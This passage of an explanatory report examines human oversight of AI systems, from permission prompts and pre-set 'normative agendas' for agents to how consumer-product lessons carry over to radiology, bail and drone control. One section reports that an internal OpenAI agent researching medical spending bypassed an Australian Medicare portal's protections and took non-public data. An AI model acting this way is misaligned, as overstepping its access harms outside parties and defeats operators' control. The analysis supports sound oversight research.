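Two further choices affect what the assistant should track. It could pursue only its user's gain or also give weight to other people's, and it could follow her preferences as they are or an idealised version of them. An assistant that follows her exact preferences may miss changes in them or keep her in a poor routine, while one that follows idealised preferences may do things she can't understand. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that there is no standard to measure such assistants against, and that the assistants will probably improve some people's lives but not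 everyone's.

Permission settings partly address the worry about boundaries, because a user can limit what the assistant spends or whom it writes to without foreseeing every situation. They protect other people much less. If an assistant books tables at three restaurants so that its user can choose on the night, the user may approve all three bookings, and two restaurants will be left with an empty table.

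Permission prompts also use up the time the agent was supposed to save. Kuilman and colleagues point out that an incompetent human assistant adds to his employer's work, because she has to check everything he does. An agent that asks about every step creates the same burden even if it is competent.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Permission prompts would probably not have helped the professor whose agent kept turning students away, because the agent acted on her immediate reasons but missed a more distant one. Baum and colleagues conclude that oversight of agents has to be partly anticipatory, meaning that the user sets the terms before the agent starts.

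Part of this idea comes from Sheridan's work on how people supervise automated machinery. A supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. The more the machine does by itself, the less monitoring can achieve, so the supervisor should spend more of their effort on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Baum and colleagues call the terms a normative agenda. It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when the agent must hand the decision back. Under the professor's agenda, the agent might have to keep up with her correspondence, never forward unpublished manuscripts, and put students ahead of journalists. It might also have to ask her before declining a third student in one week, which would have brought the pattern to her attention.

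A human secretary would pick up much of this from colleagues and conversation. The professor can't rely on an agent to learn it that way, so she has to write it down, and she won't get it right the first time. For example, a rule to decline unexpected media requests should have an exception for a journalist who is an old collaborator. She therefore has to read the agent's records from time to time and revise the agenda. Developers must also enforce what she wrote through the agent's training and hard limits on what it can access.

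Nobody has yet shown that people with such an agenda prevent more harm. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging because it suggests that people engage more with a proposal for the whole task than with its separate steps. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. An agenda that the agent ignores could also make its author feel in control, much as users were pleased with the feed settings that did nothing.

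If something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues hold the professor answerable even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. A student turned away five times could demand an explanation from her. This seems fair for a professor who can read the records and change the terms, but it is harder to defend for a customer who has clicked through a setup screen and can't tell whether the agent follows her instructions. Baum and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing a badly written agenda from one that the software translated wrongly or the agent didn't follow, because different people would be responsible. But the customer would need the developer's help to find out which had happened.

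### The Medicare breach

Both treatments focus mainly on the person an agent works for, but an agent can also affect other people. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by the Australian government, whose staff had not asked it to do anything.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. On 19 June it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it bypassed the portal's protections and retrieved public and non-public data.

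The direct damage was small. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Officials closed the portal, which researchers had relied on, and moved the data to more secure systems. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had not been asked to break in.

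The agent was following its instruction, since the data did concern medical spending. It missed the more distant reason, which any researcher would have understood, to stop or ask when refused access. An agenda could have required the agent to hand back control whenever a website denied it access. Approval prompts might also have worked, but only if someone had been there to read them. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the breach in internal training and evaluation. The company's later search for such incidents covered billions of runs, far too many for people to approve step by step.

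OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. It told the Australian agency on 10 September by emailing an address for tips from the public, and the agency's security team saw the message about a day and a half later. For 84 days, the people responsible for the portal could not respond to the breach because they didn't know about it.

They could not have prevented it through any permission setting either. The agent got around the portal's own access limits. A better-secured portal might have stopped this attempt, but only OpenAI could decide what the agent could reach and when it had to stop. Australia's government wants to give companies a stronger reason to set such limits. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

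## Whether lessons from consumer products carry over to high-stakes systems

The staff who ran Australia's Medicare portal had no control over the agent that broke into it. Someone who uses a photo app can usually change the result and is often the only person it affects. It is therefore unclear whether research on photo apps, writing assistants or video feeds can help people who design hospital software or plan air strikes.

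### Eight cases and five questions

The table compares the eight cases by who can change the result before it takes effect, what that person can see, whether anyone can recover the original, who suffers the consequences of an error, and who is accountable for it. Each row describes the usual situation.

| Case | Who can change the result | What that person sees | Way back to the original | Who bears an error | Who is accountable |
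|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone pictures | The owner, if the phone has a setting for it | The picture, and often the scene | Only if the phone saved it | The owner | The phone maker |
| AI-made pictures | The user, by prompting and editing | The whole picture | Earlier versions | Mostly the user | Whoever publishes it |
| Writing suggestions and feeds | The user | The words or videos, but not why they appeared | Deleting text; resetting a feed is harder | Mostly the user | The writer for the text, the company for the feed |
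| Medical scans | The radiologist | The rebuilt image | Often only a new scan | The patient | The doctor, hospital and manufacturer |
| Partly automated cars | The driver, within seconds | The road, but not all that the software detects | None after a crash | The driver and other road users | The driver, sometimes the manufacturer |
| Official decisions | The caseworker or manager | A score and part of the file | A fresh decision, perhaps too late | The claimant or worker | The agency or employer |
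| Military targeting | The commander or operator | Incomplete intelligence | None after a strike | The people at the target | The commander and the state |
| AI agents | The user, or a program in her place | The proposed action, but not all its effects | Depends on the action | The user or outsiders | The user or developer |

In the first three rows, the person who can change the result usually also suffers the consequences when it is wrong. Errors also harm the patient, the claimant and the people at the target, but none of them is listed in the second column.

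Some consumer products fall on the same side of this difference as professional ones. A partly automated car is a consumer product, but a cyclist can't correct its errors, just as a patient can't correct a scan. An agent resembles a photo app when it drafts a birthday message, but it resembles the benefits program when it can delete other people's data. A phone picture also moves to a different place in the table once the police use it to look for a suspect.

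### What a film quiz can show

Supporters of learning from consumer products can point to failures that occur in both kinds of system. YouTube altered finished videos without telling their makers, and a neural network removed the signs of a torn meniscus from a knee scan without any indication in the image. Defaults are powerful in both, whether they are a feed's hidden settings or the category that a Polish job centre's program assigned. Approval also becomes a habit. Some writers began accepting suggestions before reading to the end, and people testing a programming agent refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

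Researchers can easily study these failures where little is at risk, and they can cause them on purpose. For example, they can give volunteers wrong answers about films to see whether they notice, but no hospital would let them test doctors by giving real patients wrong diagnoses.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The six questions were about small visual details, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model in the study nearly always got wrong, so relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

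In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with it answered 9.2% correctly. Some people must therefore have given up answers that would have been right. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

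The AI's advice misled people even when they hadn't asked for it. When its answer appeared automatically, they declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. Many radiologists also see a program's assessment without asking for it, and the mammography experiment in which they followed wrong advice suggests that training doesn't remove the problem.

An important difference between the quiz and a hospital is that the quiz's advice was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

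### Approval in copyright and data protection law

Copyright law and data protection law are another reason to think lessons about approval apply widely. The US Copyright Office says Jason Allen did not become the author of his opera picture by choosing it from many others. According to European data protection regulators, an official who merely confirms a program's answer has not decided the case.

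With both consumer products and high-stakes systems, someone can gain by overstating the human contribution. An artist gains the right to stop others from copying a picture, and an agency avoids the rules on solely automated decisions. Other people lose out if the claim succeeds, so it makes sense for the law to consider more than whether a person made the final click.

The parallel between data protection law and copyright law fails when a person reviews the output carefully before approving it. Suppose a caseworker spends 20 minutes checking a claimant's payslips, finds that the program was right and confirms its recommendation unchanged. She has decided the case, because she would have rejected the recommendation if the payslips had shown something else. Data protection law is concerned with whether a person really considered the outcome and could have changed it, as she did and could.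 An artist who studies a generated picture for 20 minutes and keeps it unchanged has still not determined how it looks, and copyright law is concerned with where the expression came from.

The two laws also treat earlier work differently. Napoleon Sarony earned copyright in his photograph of Oscar Wilde largely by arranging the picture before he took it. But Britain's data protection regulator says that helping to design a scoring model does not count as involvement in the decisions it later produces. The difference is reasonable because the model's designer, unlike Sarony, never considered the specific case.

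Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues explain in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that medical journals' usual criteria require an author to have contributed to the research, helped draft the paper, approved the final version and accepted accountability for it. Approval is therefore necessary, but it is not enough on its own.

A benefits agency can follow copyright law in not accepting a click alone as proof of human control, but it should not adopt the whole test. Requiring caseworkers to alter a recommendation to prove that they made the decision would give them a reason to overturn correct ones.

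### Less credit but no less blame

Someone who does too little to deserve credit for a result can still deserve blame for it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that credit normally requires effort, talent or sacrifice, while recklessness or negligence is enough for blame. A student who submits an essay written by ChatGPT deserves little credit for it, however good it is. But if she carelessly publishes false medical advice from the same program, her lack of effort doesn't excuse her.

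Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether the public agrees. They surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about Robin, a fictional person who skims a blog post and publishes it. The post turns out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how the average rating differed when Robin used a standard AI tool, compared with writing the post without AI.

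| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
| United States | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher (could be chance) |
| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower (could be chance) |

A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. The survey also compared the standard tool with one that had learned from Robin's earlier writing. In Britain, the United States and Singapore, Robin got clearly more credit for a helpful post written with the personalised tool, apparently because people gave credit for the earlier work. In China the difference was small and could be due to chance.

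The asymmetry between credit and blame limits what we can learn about high-stakes systems from an authorship dispute. Allen's case is about credit, while disputes over scans, crashes and dismissals are mostly about blame. A manager who signs a dismissal notice generated by a program without reading it can't escape responsibility by arguing that approval doesn't make an artist an author.

But Robin was free to read the post properly. A caseworker with 60 files a day may not have that freedom, so it would be much harder to call her negligent. The survey also measured people's opinions, which aren't always fair. If the public blames the person nearest to the machine just as much even when AI did most of the work, that person could easily become a moral crumple zone.

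Supervising AI systems may also be unattractive work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect that some supervisors will be to blame for a system's bad results but unable to take credit for its good ones.

### A drone that would crash anyway

An employer might try to protect such people by removing their dangerous options. *Don't blame me*, the drone study from 2026, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants each watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten difficult situations and had up to seven seconds to choose an action. They all saw the same six actions, but depending on the group, a program either left all six available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

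People with one available action felt less responsible for the final crash than people with two or six, who felt about equally responsible. Only the group with one action made better decisions, so reducing six options to two did not measurably improve safety.

In the last situation, people with several options felt more responsible, even though the researchers had arranged it so that every action led to the drone crashing. This result seems to suggest that designers can remove many options as long as they leave a choice, but the feeling of responsibility depended on having a choice, whether or not it could make any difference.

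People who had no choice felt less responsible themselves, but the groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the developer. The results for the AI system are unclear because the paper's abstract reports no change, while its statistics show a difference between the groups with one and six options.

The participants weren't trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. Still, the experiment shows why a useless button that only wastes a little time in a photo app can be dangerous in a control room, where it could persuade an overseer, and later a court, that she had been in control.

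### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Lessons from consumer products may not carry over to high-stakes systems, mainly because consumers have advantages that patients and suspects lack. A woman who dislikes how an app brightened her photo can see the problem, restore the original and switch the feature off. Her satisfaction is also good evidence that the app worked well, because the quality of the picture is partly a matter of taste.

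Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what he or his radiologist would prefer. He may be satisfied with a clear result for two years before anyone discovers that it was wrong. If another hospital finds the cancer, the radiologist has little chance to learn from the mistake. She may care a great deal about her patients, but she doesn't suffer the consequences that he does.

Consumer products can therefore improve through complaints and changed settings, but a screening programme has to look for errors deliberately, as Swedish researchers did when they counted cancers that appeared after a normal mammogram. This argument is convincing about how people discover and correct errors, but less so about why they make them, since a radiologist's attention may fail for the same reasons as anyone else's.

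### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared a person working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. To put different tests on one scale, they calculated roughly:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better one alone) / typical spread of scores

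A positive value means that working together helped.

| Experiments | Average g |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, pictures or other content | +0.19 |
| The person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The pairs did much better than people working alone, by 0.64 on the same scale. On average, though, the stronger partner alone would have done better than the pair. The gain for creative tasks is based on 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is too large for chance to explain easily.

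The analysis sorted experiments by type of task, which doesn't match stakes, so it doesn't show that people and AI work well together on consumer products and badly where the stakes are high. For example, naming a bird in a photograph is a decision with almost nothing at stake, and writing a patient's discharge letter is a creative task in which an error can kill.

The relative skill of the person and the AI seems to matter more. In one set of experiments in the analysis, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

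Newer evidence may differ. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. AI models have improved since then and now beat people at many more tasks, so situations like the hotel reviews have probably become more common.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a program alone makes 50 ordinary errors and four severe ones, while a person using the program makes 70 ordinary errors and one severe one. If a severe error is *k* times as bad as an ordinary one, the person is worth including when:

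70 + k < 50 + 4k

This is true if *k* is greater than about 6.7. Few errors in a holiday album are seven times as bad as the others, but a missed cancer may be far more than seven times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that involving a person may be worthwhile for this reason even if the AI is more accurate on average. A hospital would need to show that its doctors catch the severe errors.

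### Whether higher stakes make people careful

Habitual approval would be less worrying if people became more careful when it mattered. In three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely right than wrong.

In the version that reminded people of the money before every question, those with AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also consulted the AI less often. But they still got about 76% of questions wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI, who had the same incentive, lost about half a cent.

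A bonus of a few cents poorly simulates the stakes of a decision that could cause a patient's death. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) came a little closer by asking 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks. A real AI model gave advice on 40 images and was wrong about 12. For some participants, the disease was mild and the promised bonus was £1.50. For the others, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and the promised bonus was £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target.

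The high-stakes group took longer over each image but was no more accurate, and it accepted wrong AI advice more often. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice contradicted it, but the high-stakes group showed no such benefit. The study was small, and most people in both groups gave the task the highest importance rating, so the two versions may not have felt very different.

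In another experiment, people were less willing to use an algorithm when the consequences sounded worse. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students to choose between an algorithm that would succeed 70% of the time and human experts who would succeed 60% of the time. Every student could earn €4 if the service succeeded, whatever the scenario. In scenarios about dating, recipes and weather forecasts, 70.8% chose the algorithm, compared with 50.7% in scenarios about driving, MRI scans and criminal cases.

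Choosing the experts cost a student 40 cents on average, and Filiz and colleagues regard that choice as a mistake. The choice may also have reflected a belief that a person should decide whether someone goes to prison, and a payment for success can't measure that belief.

The most reassuring result comes from a driving simulator study, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), in which 40 people could watch videos while the system drove but had to take over when needed. They spent 42% of the time looking at the videos in sunshine, but only 27% in heavy rain, when the car swerved slightly and half their pay was supposedly at risk. They also took over more often in the rain, about three times per drive instead of once.

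The swerves make this harder to interpret, because drivers may have reacted to a car that seemed unreliable rather than to the danger. Everyone also drove in sunshine first, though Ebinger and colleagues argue that practice would normally have increased their trust on the second drive.

The drivers could see the rain and feel that something was wrong with the car, whereas Johnson's participants could only look longer at the same image. Together, the experiments suggest that higher stakes help when people have some way to check the machine. Without one, extra effort may only make them more anxious about disagreeing with it.

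### Volunteers, judges and radiologists

Many experiments also leave out much of the real job. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), about a third of the studies it reviewed simulated the AI instead of using a real one, and invented tasks given to online workers who have little at stake may not represent real situations.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, give a useful way to see what is missing. When a court program and a judge both predict whether a defendant will reoffend, they use different information:

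program's prediction = f(recorded facts)

judge's prediction = g(recorded facts, unrecorded facts, noise)

A judge may learn unrecorded facts, such as an expression of remorse in court, and may also be swayed by noise, meaning irrelevant influences such as her own tiredness. A volunteer who reads a short summary of the case is exposed to neither, so the experiment may underestimate both what a judge can add to the program's score and how badly she can go wrong.

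Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override the tools that advise them, and that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges have some reason for caution. In one review of six pretrial tools, when a defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court was compared with one who did not, the tools gave the first defendant the higher score about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. But there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

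*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes an experiment on real bail cases that randomized whether the judge saw a program's recommendation. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the program or with a language model would have made those decisions worse, although today's language models are much stronger than the one tested.

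The type of judgement may explain part of the difference from the film quiz. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that researchers have mostly found too much reliance on machines in tasks like diagnosis, where the answer can in principle be checked now, and mostly too little in predictions of what people will do. The colour of a film character's clothes can also be checked now, so the quiz is probably a better guide to radiology than to bail decisions.

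Even in radiology, a test changes how people behave. Researchers often test readers on sets of images with unusually many cancers, and *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* notes that readers who know this may recall more patients. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* adds that such sets may make readers more vigilant and better at correcting errors than in routine work. The test also removes some pressures, as in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, where the doctors knew that a mistake could not lead to a lawsuit or hurt a patient.

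These differences don't all push the results in the same direction, so assuming that real doctors do better won't correct for them. Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than its error rates. If radiologists do worse with wrong advice than with right advice on the same set of images, the unusual number of cancers can't easily explain the gap.

Some behaviour appears only in real workplaces. In the German screening study, Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations the program had labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest. One reason was that doctors who had used different viewers could not easily display each other's marks in a meeting. This switching affected which patients' images a doctor read with AI, and an experiment that gave everyone the same screen would have missed it.

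### Which lessons to keep

Some lessons from consumer products apply to high-stakes systems with little adjustment. People can't correct a change they don't know about, so a hospital has as much reason as a phone maker to record what its software altered. Advice that appears before people have formed a view can affect their judgement even if they are free to reject it. A benefits agency can also learn from the test of TikTok's buttons, which measured how much influence users had instead of asking how much control they felt they had.

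Other lessons carry over only under extra conditions. Keeping the original protects the owner of a photo almost indefinitely, but it protects a claimant only if someone with the authority to restore her payments notices the mistake before she loses her home. For a fast scan, the stored measurements may be too few to show what is missing. After a strike, records can only supply facts for an investigation.

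Asking people to approve fewer things can help in both consumer products and high-stakes systems, but only if someone first identifies the cases where an error would be severe. Letting people adjust a program's results may make them more willing to use it, but a court or hospital should also require evidence that the adjustments improve its decisions.

User satisfaction is a fair standard for a picture of a birthday party, but it is the most misleading one to carry over to high-stakes systems. In diagnosis, it can reward a system that makes doctors feel confident when they are wrong, as the AI did in the film quiz. Designers would be equally mistaken to assume that people who click carelessly at home will supervise well once lives depend on them.

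Consent also has less force when the risks fall on others. A phone owner may accept invented detail in her own pictures because she likes how they look. A driver may accept that her car sometimes brakes late, but the cyclist in front of her has not agreed to that risk.
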